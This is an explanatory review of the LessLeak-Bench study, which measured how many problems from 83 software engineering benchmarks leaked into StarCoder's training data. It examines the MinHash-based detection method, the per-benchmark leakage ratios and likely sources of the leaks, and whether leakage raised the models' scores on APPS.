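# LessLeak-Bench: data leakage across 83 software engineering benchmarks

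## How the study searched for leaked problems

Data leakage, or contamination, occurs when a language model's training data contains a benchmark's problems. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, for copies of problems from 83 software engineering benchmarks. Average leakage was low, at 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++, but QuixBugs, a small bug-repair benchmark, had leaked completely. StarCoder models scored higher on leaked problems than on others.

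A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each problem, or sample, comes with a reference answer. In software engineering, a sample might ask a model to write a function that fits a description, repair a faulty program, or decide whether a piece of code has a security hole. Models acquire much of their skill before they are tested, in pre-training, by learning to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of text and code called the pre-training corpus. For a code model, much of that corpus comes from GitHub, where programmers publish their work. Some of them publish copies of benchmarks there, and many more publish their answers to the exercises that benchmark authors took their problems from.

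Leakage makes a score ambiguous. If a model solves 40 problems out of 100, and its training data contained 20 of those 40, it may have worked out all 40 answers or recalled half of them from memory. The score is 40% either way, but recalling answers doesn't help a model solve unpublished problems. Zhou and colleagues also worry that leakage unfairly favours models in comparisons with traditional program analysis tools, which don't learn from training data.

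LessLeak-Bench defines leakage in two ways, where C is the data used to construct a model and E is the evaluation data. Exact leakage occurs when the two sets share at least one element, E ∩ C ≠ ∅. Semantic leakage occurs when some sample x in E and some item y in C are equivalent in meaning, f(x, y) = 1, where f returns 1 for equivalent items and 0 otherwise. Semantic leakage doesn't depend on where y came from, so it can occur even if y is a function written by a programmer who had never heard of the benchmark. A single leaked sample is enough to meet either definition, so the study measures the degree of leakage with the leakage ratio, the number of leaked samples divided by the total number of samples in the benchmark.

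Zhou and colleagues give no procedure for computing the function f. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same thing, and people make that judgment in the study. People cannot read millions of files, so a program has to select the pairs they check. The reliability of the leakage ratios depends heavily on how the program selects those pairs.

### The model and the benchmarks

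Searching for leaked problems requires a model's training data, which few developers publish. When the study began in April 2024, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the available code models for public weights and training data, good results on HumanEval and MBPP (two popular sets of short Python exercises), and influence on later models. The openness requirement excluded GPT-4, as well as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. StarCoder, released in 2023, and its successor StarCoder2 were the strongest of the fully open models. StarCoder solved 33.6% of HumanEval at the first attempt and StarCoder2 solved 46.3%. On MBPP, StarCoder scored slightly higher, with 52.7% against 50.6%.

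Zhou and colleagues chose the older corpus, StarCoder's, because other teams had built on it. WizardCoder, PanGu-Coder2 and OctoPack are StarCoder with further training, and CodeShell's developers reused its data, so any problems that leaked into StarCoder's corpus also leaked into theirs. The argument is weaker for DeepSeek-Coder, whose developers collected their own GitHub code using similar filters. Zhou and colleagues did not search DeepSeek-Coder's data. They first call their findings "likely applicable" to it, but later list it without that hedge among the models to which the findings apply.

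The corpus, which Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe in *StarCoder*, derives from *The Stack*, a public collection of more than 6 TB of permissively licensed code in 358 programming languages that the open research collaboration BigCode assembled from GitHub. The StarCoder team selected 86 languages, removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest, which left about 306 million files, or 816 GB. Zhou and colleagues searched the Python, Java and C/C++ parts, which they put at 12, 20 and 14 million files. These figures match the counts of source files in *StarCoder* (12.9, 20.1 and 14.9 million), and the three parts together hold about 250 GB, a little under a third of the corpus. Judging by the counts, the search excluded the GitHub issues, Git commits and Jupyter notebooks on which StarCoder also trained. It also did not look for a Python problem's solution among the Java files.

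The team started from a survey of 395 papers on language models in software engineering, published between January 2017 and January 2024. They collected the benchmarks those papers had used to evaluate models, followed citations to find more, and dropped any whose data they could not obtain. They preferred covering a range of tasks to including many benchmarks for one task. They counted each variant as a separate benchmark, which gives 36 for Python, 27 for Java and 20 for C/C++, with roughly 109,000 samples in all. The total of 83 therefore overstates the variety somewhat. CodeEditorBench, with four tasks in three languages, accounts for twelve of them, and SWE-Bench, a collection of real GitHub issues for a model to fix, is counted twice, once in full and once as a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

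### From 1.7 trillion pairs to 6,691

Zhou and colleagues call their procedure DetectLeak. It searches for matches between every sample and every corpus file in the same language. For Python, 46,000 samples and 12 million files make 552 billion pairs. For Java, 42,000 samples and 20 million files make 840 billion, and for C/C++, 21,000 samples and 14 million files make 294 billion. These rounded counts give a total of 1.69 trillion pairs. The unrounded file counts from Li and colleagues give 1.75 trillion, which fits the "over 1.7 trillion" comparisons that the study reports. To avoid comparing every pair directly, the team used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (MinHash+LSH), a technique for finding similar documents, in the implementation that the BigCode project had written to clean its own data.

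The researchers chose MinHash+LSH over two alternatives because it needs no training and treats code and prose alike. A search for exact matches would miss copies in which variables had been renamed. Tools for detecting code clones often need training examples similar to the data being searched, and their developers tend to test them on Java. These tools also handle only code, whereas a SWE-Bench sample also contains an issue report in English.

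The first step turns each document into a set of n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Mou (2023), in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, explains the method with toy sentences, including "Deduplication is so much fun!" and "Deduplication is so much fun and easy!". DetectLeak uses 2-grams, or word pairs. The shorter sentence has four, and the longer one has those four plus two more. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements across both, here 4/6, or 0.67. DetectLeak's threshold is 0.7, so this pair would not reach the annotators, even though the sentences differ by only two words.

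Matching on word pairs (2-grams) tolerates small edits better than matching on longer units. Changing one word in the middle of a text alters at most two 2-grams but up to five 5-grams. Li and colleagues used 5-grams, also with a threshold of 0.7, to remove near-duplicates from StarCoder's corpus. However, shorter units produce more false positives. Mou reports many with single words and far fewer with 5-grams. Zhou and colleagues chose 2-grams and the 0.7 threshold after small trials, but they do not report the results.

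The second step, MinHash, compresses each set into a short list of numbers called its signature. A hash function assigns each n-gram an effectively random number, and the signature records the smallest number in the set. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions, recording one number for each. For each function, every n-gram in the union of two sets is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two sets' minima match exactly when the n-gram with the smallest number is in both sets. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, and the share of matching positions in the signatures estimates it. In Mou's example, which uses three-word units and five hash values, the signatures of the two sentences match in four of five positions, which gives an estimate of 0.8 when the true similarity is 0.6. Five values are too few for a good estimate, and BigCode used 256 for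 The Stack.

Comparing signatures pair by pair would still take trillions of operations. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each signature into b bands of r numbers and putting documents into the same bucket whenever they agree on an entire band. With two bands of two numbers, Mou's sentences match on the first band and differ on the second, and one match is enough to make them a candidate pair. If two documents have Jaccard similarity s, they agree on all r numbers of a given band with probability s^r and fail to do so with probability 1 − s^r. The probability that they agree on at least one of the b bands is

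1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Zhou and colleagues do not report b and r. With 20 bands of 10 numbers, chosen here only as an illustration, a pair with similarity 0.5 becomes a candidate with probability of about 0.02, a pair at 0.7 with probability 0.44, one at 0.8 with probability 0.90 and one at 0.9 with probability 0.9998. This steep rise makes the method useful, but with these values the search would miss more than half of the pairs at the 0.7 threshold. More bands or shorter ones would catch more of these pairs but also let in more unrelated ones. A MinHash script hosted by Hugging Face sets b and r automatically by minimising a weighted sum of these two kinds of error.

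In the last automatic step, DetectLeak calculates the Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and flags the pair if it exceeds 0.7. This left 6,691 of the 1.7 trillion possible pairs, involving about 2% of the benchmark samples.

### Labelling by people

Eight annotators then read the flagged pairs. They were three postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and a master's student, all with at least four years of programming experience. Two of them independently gave each pair one of four labels, and a third decided if they disagreed. Pairs labelled "not related" or "related but not duplicates" counted as non-duplicates. The other two labels counted as leakage: "semantically equivalent", for code that does the same thing with renamed identifiers or small additions and deletions, and "exact copies", for code that differs only in formatting or comments.

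The annotators rarely disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when two people always agree, averaged 0.94 over the four labels and 0.96 for whether a pair was a duplicate. With duplicates making up about 29% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.96 means the annotators agreed on roughly 98% of pairs and disagreed on a little over a hundred. Kappa can't detect a mistaken idea of equivalence that both annotators share, but agreement this high makes it unlikely that careless labelling distorted the ratios much.

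The annotators confirmed 1,950 pairs as duplicates and rejected 4,741, for a total of 6,691. Another passage in the paper gives the total as 6,643, and the rows of the results tables add up to 6,667 flagged pairs and 1,926 confirmed ones. The tables also imply 4,741 rejected pairs, and the discrepancies are too small to affect the findings.

The study needed people to check the flagged pairs because many were not duplicates. Three benchmarks produced almost four fifths of these false alarms. SWE-Bench had 2,175 flagged pairs, of which 221 were duplicates, and two Java code-review benchmarks had 1,787, none of which were duplicates. One source of false alarms is the BigCode script, which splits text at every character that is not a letter or digit and so discards the operators. The filter therefore treats "return a + b" and "return a - b" as the same text, although a person can easily see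 that they are different programs.

### What the filter misses

The study's definition covers semantic leakage, but its search could find such leakage only where the wording had stayed nearly the same. Annotators can reject wrongly flagged pairs, but they never see the ones that the DetectLeak filter misses. For example, renaming the variables in "def add(a, b): return a + b" to x and y leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the study's definition counts the result as a semantic copy. Each version has five distinct word pairs, but they share only "def add" out of nine in total, so their similarity is 0.11 (or 3/13, about 0.23, if the splitter keeps the empty strings between neighbouring punctuation marks). DetectLeak would discard the two versions before an annotator could judge them equivalent.

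Length is a bigger obstacle than renaming. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in their union, so it can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If a solution with 60 distinct word pairs is copied exactly into a file that has 600, the similarity is at most 0.1. It could exceed 0.7 only if the file had no more than 85 distinct pairs, including the solution's 60.

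This matters because the units on the corpus side were whole files. Zhou and colleagues count 12 million Python "samples" in the corpus, the same number they give elsewhere for Python files, and they do not describe splitting files into functions. Based on totals from Li and colleagues, the average Python file is about 4,700 bytes long, so a 300-character solution would make up about 6% of it. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether they compared these files with the benchmark's problem statements, reference answers or both. If they used both, a file containing only the answer would score even lower.

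An earlier search of the same Python data suggests how much a whole-file comparison can miss. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, rejected document-level matching because the other functions in a file add too much noise. They moved a window as long as the reference solution through the files one character at a time and scored each position by edit distance. For each problem, they then ran the 500 closest passages through a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores names. They found perfect matches, by one measure or the other, for 31 of HumanEval's 164 solutions and 104 of the 500 in MBPP's test set. DetectLeak found 3 leaked samples in HumanEval and 4 among all 974 in MBPP.

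One of their near matches is a function from The Stack that checks whether a list called "graph" has repeated entries. Apart from its names and return values, it is identical to the reference answer to an MBPP problem. The two functions share 3 of 25 distinct word pairs, a similarity of 0.12, so DetectLeak would have missed the match even if the function had been in its own file.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from Riddell and colleagues' looser matching. They acknowledge false positives and give an example in which the detector gave a perfect score to a match between a function that counts the list entries that are zero or less and one that counts those that are zero or more. Many MBPP solutions are also so short that programmers will repeatedly write the same code without copying. Their counts of 31 and 104 are therefore not reliable measures of leakage. But false positives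 would have to make up nine tenths of the HumanEval matches to bring the count down to DetectLeak's, and nothing in their examples suggests a rate that high.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reached a similar count with a different method. They used a language model's numerical representations of text to find the closest training item for each problem, then asked GPT-4 whether the item was a rephrased version. They identified rephrased versions of 26 HumanEval problems in a 2.4 GB subset of StarCoder's data, well under 1% of the full dataset. In a separate test with known answers, a search for shared 10-grams, a common way to clean training data, found none of the rephrased programs. GPT-4 can misjudge whether two programs are equivalent, but it made very few mistakes on the same test.

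Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic step "could miss some cases", but they did not estimate how many. They could have planted altered copies of known problems in the corpus, some with new variable names and some inside longer files, and counted how many the search found. Without such a test, the leakage ratios are lower bounds, apart from a few labelling errors. The size of the shortfall will depend on the benchmark, because DetectLeak works best when a sample fills a whole file, such as a QuixBugs program or a contest solution saved on its own, and worst on short functions like those in HumanEval and MBPP.

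## How much leaked, from which benchmarks, and why

The results tables add up to 1,531 leaked samples, about 1.4% of all the samples in the study. Of these, 606 are in the Python benchmarks, 817 in Java and 108 in C/C++. BigCloneBench, a Java benchmark for tools that recognise pieces of code doing the same job, accounts for a third of the total. No leaked samples were found in 45 of the 83 benchmarks. The Python total probably counts 53 samples twice, because the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified also belong to the full SWE-Bench.

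| Benchmark | Task | Language | Leaked samples | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Program repair | Python | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | Java | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Program repair | Python | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
| CodeEditorBench, debugging | Code editing | Python | 38 of 356 | 10.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing GitHub issues | Python | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
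| CodeEditorBench, new requirement | Code editing | Java | 43 of 433 | 9.9% |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing GitHub issues | Python | 220 of about 2,520 | 8.7% |
| CodeEditorBench, new requirement | Code editing | C/C++ | 44 of 530 | 8.3% |
| CodeEditorBench, new requirement | Code editing | Python | 35 of 488 | 7.2% |
| EvoCodeBench | Code generation | Python | 18 of 275 | 6.5% |
| CodeEditorBench, debugging | Code editing | C/C++ | 15 of 336 | 4.5% |
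| CodeEditorBench, seven other variants | Editing, translation | All three | 8 of 3,315 | 0% to 1.1% |
| HumanEval | Code generation | Python | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| APPS | Code generation | Python | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% (printed as 10.8%) |
| MBPP | Code generation | Python | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
| Defects4J | Program repair | Java | 2 of 483 | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, three variants | Code generation, execution, testing | Python | 0 of 1,432 | 0% |

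### What the averages mean

The averages of 4.8%, 2.8% and 0.7% give every benchmark the same weight, so QuixBugs, with 40 problems, counts as much as APPS, with 10,000. QuixBugs alone contributes 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points for Python. Pooling the samples so that each problem has the same weight gives quite different figures.

| Language | Published mean | Mean without the most leaked benchmark | Pooled over samples | Benchmarks with no leaks |
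|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4.8% | 2.0% (without QuixBugs) | 1.3% | 17 of 36 |
| Java | 2.8% | 0.7% (without BigCloneBench) | 1.9% | 16 of 27 |
| C/C++ | 0.7% | 0.3% (without one CodeEditorBench variant) | 0.5% | 12 of 20 |

The median leakage ratio is zero for Java and C/C++ and about 0.03% for Python, so the typical benchmark leaked less than any of these averages suggest. Zhou and colleagues point out that Java's mean ratio is notably lower than Python's, but Java's ratio is higher when the samples are pooled. In the pooled ratios, QuixBugs, with 40 samples, adds less than 0.1 percentage points to Python's figure, while BigCloneBench, with 912, still adds 1.2 points to Java's. The difference between the languages therefore depends mostly on which benchmarks the team happened to include.

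The mean is just as sensitive to outliers for program repair, where Zhou and colleagues report 12.5% leakage across nine benchmarks and conclude that leakage is a significant challenge for the task. Without QuixBugs, the mean is 1.5%. Most of that comes from BugsInPy, and the other seven benchmarks average less than 0.2%. Across all nine benchmarks, 131 of roughly 26,900 samples leaked, or 0.5%. The data supports the paper's conclusion for QuixBugs and BugsInPy, but not for program repair in general.

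For code generation, Zhou and colleagues report a mean leakage ratio of 0.62% across 33 benchmarks, 26 of which had no leaks. Almost half of that mean comes from what looks like an arithmetic error in the entry for APPS, a collection of Python problems from coding websites. The results table gives APPS a ratio of 10.8%, but it lists 108 leaked samples out of 10,000, which is 1.08%.

The printed ratio most likely has a misplaced decimal point, because the ratios for the other 82 benchmarks all agree with their counts and sizes. The printed figure would be right if the team had searched only 1,000 of the problems, but the paper includes no such statement and no correction, and its total of 46,000 Python samples adds up only if APPS contributes all 10,000. Using only the 5,000 problems in the APPS test set would give 2.2%, which doesn't match either.

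If the leakage rate for APPS is 1.08%, the mean for code generation benchmarks falls to about 0.32% and the mean for Python benchmarks falls to 4.5%. APPS also drops out of the ten most leaked benchmarks, and EvoCodeBench replaces it.

### Copied benchmarks and shared projects

Zhou and colleagues traced the leaked samples to the GitHub repositories that contained them. They attribute the high leakage ratios to copied benchmarks, source projects that appear in both the benchmark and the corpus, published LeetCode solutions, and GitHub issues.

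QuixBugs is the clearest case. It consists of classic algorithms with a bug on a single line, together with the corrected versions, and StarCoder's corpus included the whole benchmark in a repository called PatrickShaw/QuixBugs. The 40 samples produced 84 confirmed pairs, about two each, as expected if each sample matched both the buggy and the corrected program. StarCoder therefore probably trained on the fixes as well as the bugs. Removing near-duplicates from a corpus doesn't prevent this, because it leaves one copy of each file, which is enough to leak a benchmark.

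The leakage in BigCloneBench is harder to explain. Of the 912 samples in the study, 508 (55.7%) had leaked, but that rate applies only to those samples, and the full benchmark has more than six million pairs of matching code. Zhou and colleagues traced 504 of the leaked samples to one repository, cragkhit/elasticsearch. BigCloneBench's developers had built it by searching IJaDataset, a collection of 25,000 open-source Java systems, for code that performs common functions. Zhou and colleagues infer that IJaDataset probably contains Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, and that the benchmark and the training corpus therefore took code from the same project. They couldn't confirm this because the download link for IJaDataset had expired.

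This repository, too, seems more likely to have contained a copy of benchmark data, because one project among 25,000 is unlikely to have supplied more than half of the samples. The account name is also the e-mail name of Chaiyong Ragkhitwetsagul, who worked on Siamese, a search engine for copied Java code, and evaluated it on BigCloneBench. Siamese runs on Elasticsearch, and the installation instructions for the version published by UCL-CREST, a research centre at University College London, begin with downloading Elasticsearch. The repository may be a working copy of Elasticsearch with test data stored inside.

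The counts fit this explanation. BigCloneBench had 513 confirmed pairs for 508 leaked samples, so almost every sample matched exactly one file. Since DetectLeak compared samples with whole files, a short piece of code could match only a file that contained little else, and ordinary Elasticsearch source files are usually much longer. This is still an inference from names and numbers, and confirming it would require checking the repository's files.

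A third repository, sgholamian/log-aware-clone-detection, supplied 229 confirmed pairs. Zhou and colleagues list it but don't discuss it, though its name suggests that it, too, holds research data. LogBench is a Java benchmark for writing the log messages that record what a program is doing. Its two variants had 234 confirmed pairs between them, so this repository is probably the source of nearly all their leakage (3.7% and 2.4%).

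These three repositories account for 830 of the 1,950 confirmed pairs, or 43%. Zhou and colleagues advise model developers to exclude repositories whose name or README file identifies them as copies of a benchmark. Checking names would have caught PatrickShaw/QuixBugs but missed the other two repositories, which supplied more pairs. To catch those, a developer would have to compare their files with the benchmarks.

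BugsInPy is the clearest example of a benchmark that shares source projects with the corpus. It collects real bugs from 17 Python projects, and Zhou and colleagues found six of those projects in the corpus. However, this doesn't establish that StarCoder saw the repairs, because the corpus may contain a file from before or after the fix. DetectLeak can barely distinguish the two. In a file with 600 distinct word pairs, a fix that replaces ten of them leaves a similarity of 590/610, or 0.97, between the two versions. The annotators' label for semantically equivalent code also allowed small additions and deletions.

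A leaked BugsInPy sample could therefore mean that StarCoder's training data contained the corrected code, or that it contained only the faulty code, which a repair benchmark gives to the model anyway. Training on the faulty code may still help a model, but much less than training on the fix.

Li and colleagues also trained StarCoder on 7.7 million files of Git commits, which record individual changes to a project. Each training example contained the code before the change, the programmer's message describing it, and the code after it. A commit that fixes a bug in BugsInPy would therefore show the model the bug and its fix together. Zhou and colleagues apparently didn't search the commits, so their leakage ratios for program repair could miss the leaks that would help a model most.

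### LeetCode solutions

LeetCode is a website with programming exercises for job interview preparation, and many users publish their solutions on GitHub. Zhou and colleagues attribute the leakage of APPS and four of the CodeEditorBench variants to such repositories. Among the sources of duplicates, they found 36 repositories with "leetcode" in the name for APPS and between 9 and 20 for each of these CodeEditorBench variants.

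This leakage came from many small sources. Apart from the three research-related repositories, none of the twenty repositories with the most confirmed pairs supplied more than 37, and most supplied fewer than 20. The same problems also appeared repeatedly in the corpus, even though the StarCoder team had removed near-duplicates. For example, 43 leaked samples from the Java version of CodeEditorBench's task of adapting a program to a new requirement produced 113 confirmed pairs, an average of 2.6 per sample.

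Li and colleagues also tried to keep APPS out of the training data by removing files that contained its docstrings, the text that describes each problem, but they did not remove its solutions. A file with a LeetCode answer but not the problem text would have passed this filter. That may explain why leaked APPS samples remained in the corpus.

In CodeEditorBench, the variants for adapting a program to a new requirement had leakage rates of 7% to 10% in all three languages, while the three translation variants had only one leaked sample in total. The benchmark's use of LeetCode doesn't by itself explain this difference, and the paper doesn't discuss it. Zhou and colleagues describe CodeEditorBench as a collection from various sources, including LeetCode, so some tasks may contain fewer LeetCode problems than others. The texts that DetectLeak compared may also have differed between tasks.

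Zhou and colleagues recommend that model developers exclude repositories with names containing "leetcode" or terms such as "data-structures". This would remove many of the leaked solutions, but it would also discard ordinary training material and miss some of the sources they identified, including one called LCode and two called competitive-programming. Benchmark developers can avoid the problem more easily by not taking exercises from websites such as LeetCode, which the paper also recommends, or by using only exercises published after a model's release.

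### SWE-Bench and the GitHub issues

Zhou and colleagues attribute SWE-Bench's 8.7% leakage to the GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) in StarCoder's training data. But their search probably found no leakage of that kind, because it apparently covered only source files and not the roughly 30.9 million issue conversations that Li and colleagues list separately.

The matches must therefore have come from source code, most likely copies of the projects that SWE-Bench uses. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark draws on just 12 Python repositories. This makes it similar to BugsInPy, and it is likewise unclear whether the corpus contained the code from before or after the fix.

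The explanation based on issues may still be correct for StarCoder, although the search didn't test it. Li and colleagues trained the model on conversations from issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), after removing bot messages and very short issues. Those conversations could easily include discussions of SWE-Bench bugs, which sometimes contain the solution. If they do, the leakage ratio for SWE-Bench is too low, but Zhou and colleagues' data isn't enough to calculate by how much.

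The counts for the two versions of SWE-Bench are also difficult to reconcile. Only 221 of the 2,175 flagged pairs were duplicates in the full benchmark, compared with 53 of 59 in SWE-Bench Verified, which contains about a fifth of the same problems. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the subset would have almost 400 of them instead of six. Perhaps a few problems outside the subset each matched hundreds of unrelated files, or the team prepared the text of the two versions differently. Until someone explains the gap, the difference between the leakage rates, 8.7% for the full benchmark and 10.6% for Verified, is not good evidence that the human-checked problems leaked more.

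### Why some low ratios say little about the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues describe benchmarks with low or zero leakage as suitable for evaluating language models reliably. In several cases, however, the leakage ratio is low because of how StarCoder's developers prepared their data, or because the benchmark is newer than the corpus.

Before training, Li and colleagues removed files containing docstrings or solutions from HumanEval or MBPP. They also removed files containing prompts from DS-1000, a set of data science problems for which DetectLeak found no leaks. Few files matched, and Python had the most, with 558. Because DetectLeak searched a corpus that the developers had already cleaned of these benchmarks, the ratios of 1.8% for HumanEval and 0.4% for MBPP mainly measure what the cleaning missed. These ratios can't be used to estimate leakage for a model whose developers skipped this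 step.

HumanEval had certainly leaked onto GitHub by then. When BigCode searched The Stack for exact copies of the problem descriptions, it found HumanEval in every Python subset it examined, but MBPP only in the subsets that were not limited to permissive licences. StarCoder's low ratio for MBPP may also be partly due to the licence restriction, and a developer who trained on all public code would have been more likely to include MBPP.

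The cleaning relied on exact text matches, which may be why seven samples from the two benchmarks survived. For the next model, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a stricter procedure that ignores spaces and line breaks. The original filter would have missed a copy that differed only in indentation. All six Java and C++ translations of HumanEval and MBPP had a leakage ratio of zero. The cleaning could also have lowered these ratios, because it wasn't limited to Python and the translations keep much of the original English wording.

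LiveCodeBench's leakage ratio of zero was almost certain before the search began. The Stack contains code from 2015 to 2022, and Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues note that LiveCodeBench collects contest problems from May 2023 onwards, so the corpus could contain a solution only if a contest had reused an older problem. The result doesn't carry over to models trained more recently, because their data can include solutions published after those contests. ClassEval, a set of 100 hand-written tasks published in 2023, also had no leaks, and its date is enough to explain that.

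Other benchmark developers tried to avoid leakage, with mixed success. *ConDefects* (2024) collected real faults chosen to avoid overlap with the training data of existing models, and DetectLeak found that 8 of about 2,860 samples (0.3%) had leaked. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues credit EvoCodeBench with reducing leakage from 41.47% to 2.18%, but Zhou and colleagues found 18 of its 275 samples (6.5%) in StarCoder's data. The two groups may define leakage differently. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues also warn that choosing recent material isn't enough to prevent leakage, because programmers often copy code between projects, so a new repository can contain code that is years old.

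DetectLeak found only 2 leaked samples among the 483 (0.4%) in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, compared with 55 of 501 in BugsInPy, a similar benchmark for Python. Neither filtering nor dates can explain the low ratio, because Li and colleagues did not list Defects4J among the benchmarks they removed, and it dates from 2014. The projects' code may have changed too much to match the samples by the time BigCode collected it, or the corpus may lack many of the relevant files. DetectLeak may also have missed short samples inside long files, in which case StarCoder had seen much more of Defects4J than 0.4%.

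## Whether leakage raised scores, and whether a model reveals it

A leaked sample raises a model's score only if the model learned enough from it to solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Zhou and colleagues tested for this effect on one benchmark, APPS. It had enough leaked problems for a comparison, and it comes with about 21 test cases per problem, so a program can check the answers.

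### The APPS experiment

The team split the 5,000 problems in the APPS test set into leaked and non-leaked groups and gave them to three smaller StarCoder models, with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts were zero-shot, containing the problem but no worked examples. The team measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests.

| Measure | 7B, leaked | 7B, non-leaked | 3B, leaked | 3B, non-leaked | 1B, leaked | 1B, non-leaked |
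|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| pass@2 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| pass@3 | 13.3% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% | 0.9% |

The study's best-known result is that StarCoder-7B scored 4.9 times higher on leaked problems than on the others, with a pass@1 of 4.4% against 0.9%. The ratio is about 9 for the 3B model and 12 for the 1B model. The gap is 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points for all three, and the ratio grows only because the smaller models solved fewer of the non-leaked problems, so it doesn't mean that they remembered more.

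Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the 108 leaked APPS problems were in the test set, but only two numbers up to 108 can produce both 13.3% and 11.1%. One is 45, of which the 7B model solved six and the smaller models five each. The other is 90, with twice as many solved. The first is more plausible because 45 is close to half of 108. If this inference is right, the headline figure is based on six solved problems.

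The model solved six of the 45 leaked problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval for pass@3 of about 6% to 26%, or 3 to 12 times the 2.2% rate on non-leaked problems. If its true success rate on leaked problems were also 2.2%, it would solve six or more in only about one of every 2,000 such experiments. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

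The scores on leaked problems also don't look like word-for-word recall. Pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are in the ratio 1:2:3, as the usual pass@k formula gives when exactly one of three programs is correct for each solved problem. A model that had memorised a solution should reproduce it more than once in three attempts. The 7B model was slightly more consistent on the non-leaked problems, with about 1.2 correct programs per solved problem.

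Zhou and colleagues suggest that the problems were too complex for the models to memorise fully. Another possible reason is that StarCoder's developers had removed files containing APPS problem descriptions, so the models may have seen many solutions without the problems.

### Were the leaked problems easier?

The leaked APPS problems may have been easier than the others even before any leakage. Many of the leaks came from collections of LeetCode solutions, and programmers probably publish more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. APPS has introductory, interview and competition problems, but LessLeak-Bench does not report a comparison of leaked and non-leaked problems of the same level.

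There is some evidence for this from another corpus. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for equivalents of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Problems with lower difficulty ratings were more likely to have one. If the same is true of APPS and StarCoder, some of the gap would have existed without any leakage. Comparing problems within each difficulty level would help measure how much. Leaks that LessLeak-Bench missed instead shrink the gap, because they raise the score of the supposedly clean group.

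### The effect on the whole score

Even if leakage caused the entire gap in pass rate between leaked problems and the others, it barely changed StarCoder-7B's overall score on APPS. Let f be the share of leaked problems, p the pass rate on them and q the pass rate on the others. The overall score is fp + (1 − f)q, which exceeds q by f(p − q). With 45 leaked problems out of 5,000, f is 0.9%, and leakage would raise pass@1 from 0.90% to about 0.93%. With 90 leaked problems, pass@1 would be 0.96%.

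By the same formula, a model that perfectly recalled all 45 leaked solutions would gain less than one percentage point on APPS. On BugsInPy, where 11% of the samples leaked, perfect recall could raise the score by up to 11 points, but Zhou and colleagues did not run any models on it. They conclude from the APPS experiment that leakage can lead to "significantly inflated metrics". Their data supports this for the leaked problems, but not for the overall APPS score.

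*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 4.9-fold difference as applying to all 108 leaked problems, but the experiment covered only those in the test set.

### Training on reworded problems

A more direct way to measure the effect of leakage is to deliberately train a model on copies of benchmark problems and test it before and after. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with MBPP. They split the benchmark in half, fine-tuned (further trained) Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. Some runs used exact duplicates, and others used semantic duplicates, which pose or solve the same problem in different words or code.

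Exact duplicates raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the half they came from, but only to 48.8% on the other half, a change smaller than the standard error. Semantic duplicates had a weaker but broader effect, raising accuracy to 55.1% on the first half and 53.6% on the other. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The seven-point gain on the unseen half is uncertain, because it is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. Also, Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the semantic duplicates. Olmo 3 may have learned something about programming from Claude's solutions, which would explain the improvement on HumanEval. But if training on some of a benchmark's problems does help with the rest, the APPS experiment understates the effect of leakage, because the non-leaked scores would have risen too.

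A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. The team estimated that, for any given MBPP problem, about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples were semantic duplicates. To match this rate for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, they mixed four reworded versions of each of 125 murder mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other mysteries than models trained without the duplicates.

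This dose is less realistic than it sounds, because the team duplicated all 125 mysteries at once and they made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also came from the model trained on clean data getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that reworded problems can raise scores on problems that never leaked, but it didn't involve code or a pre-training corpus like StarCoder's.

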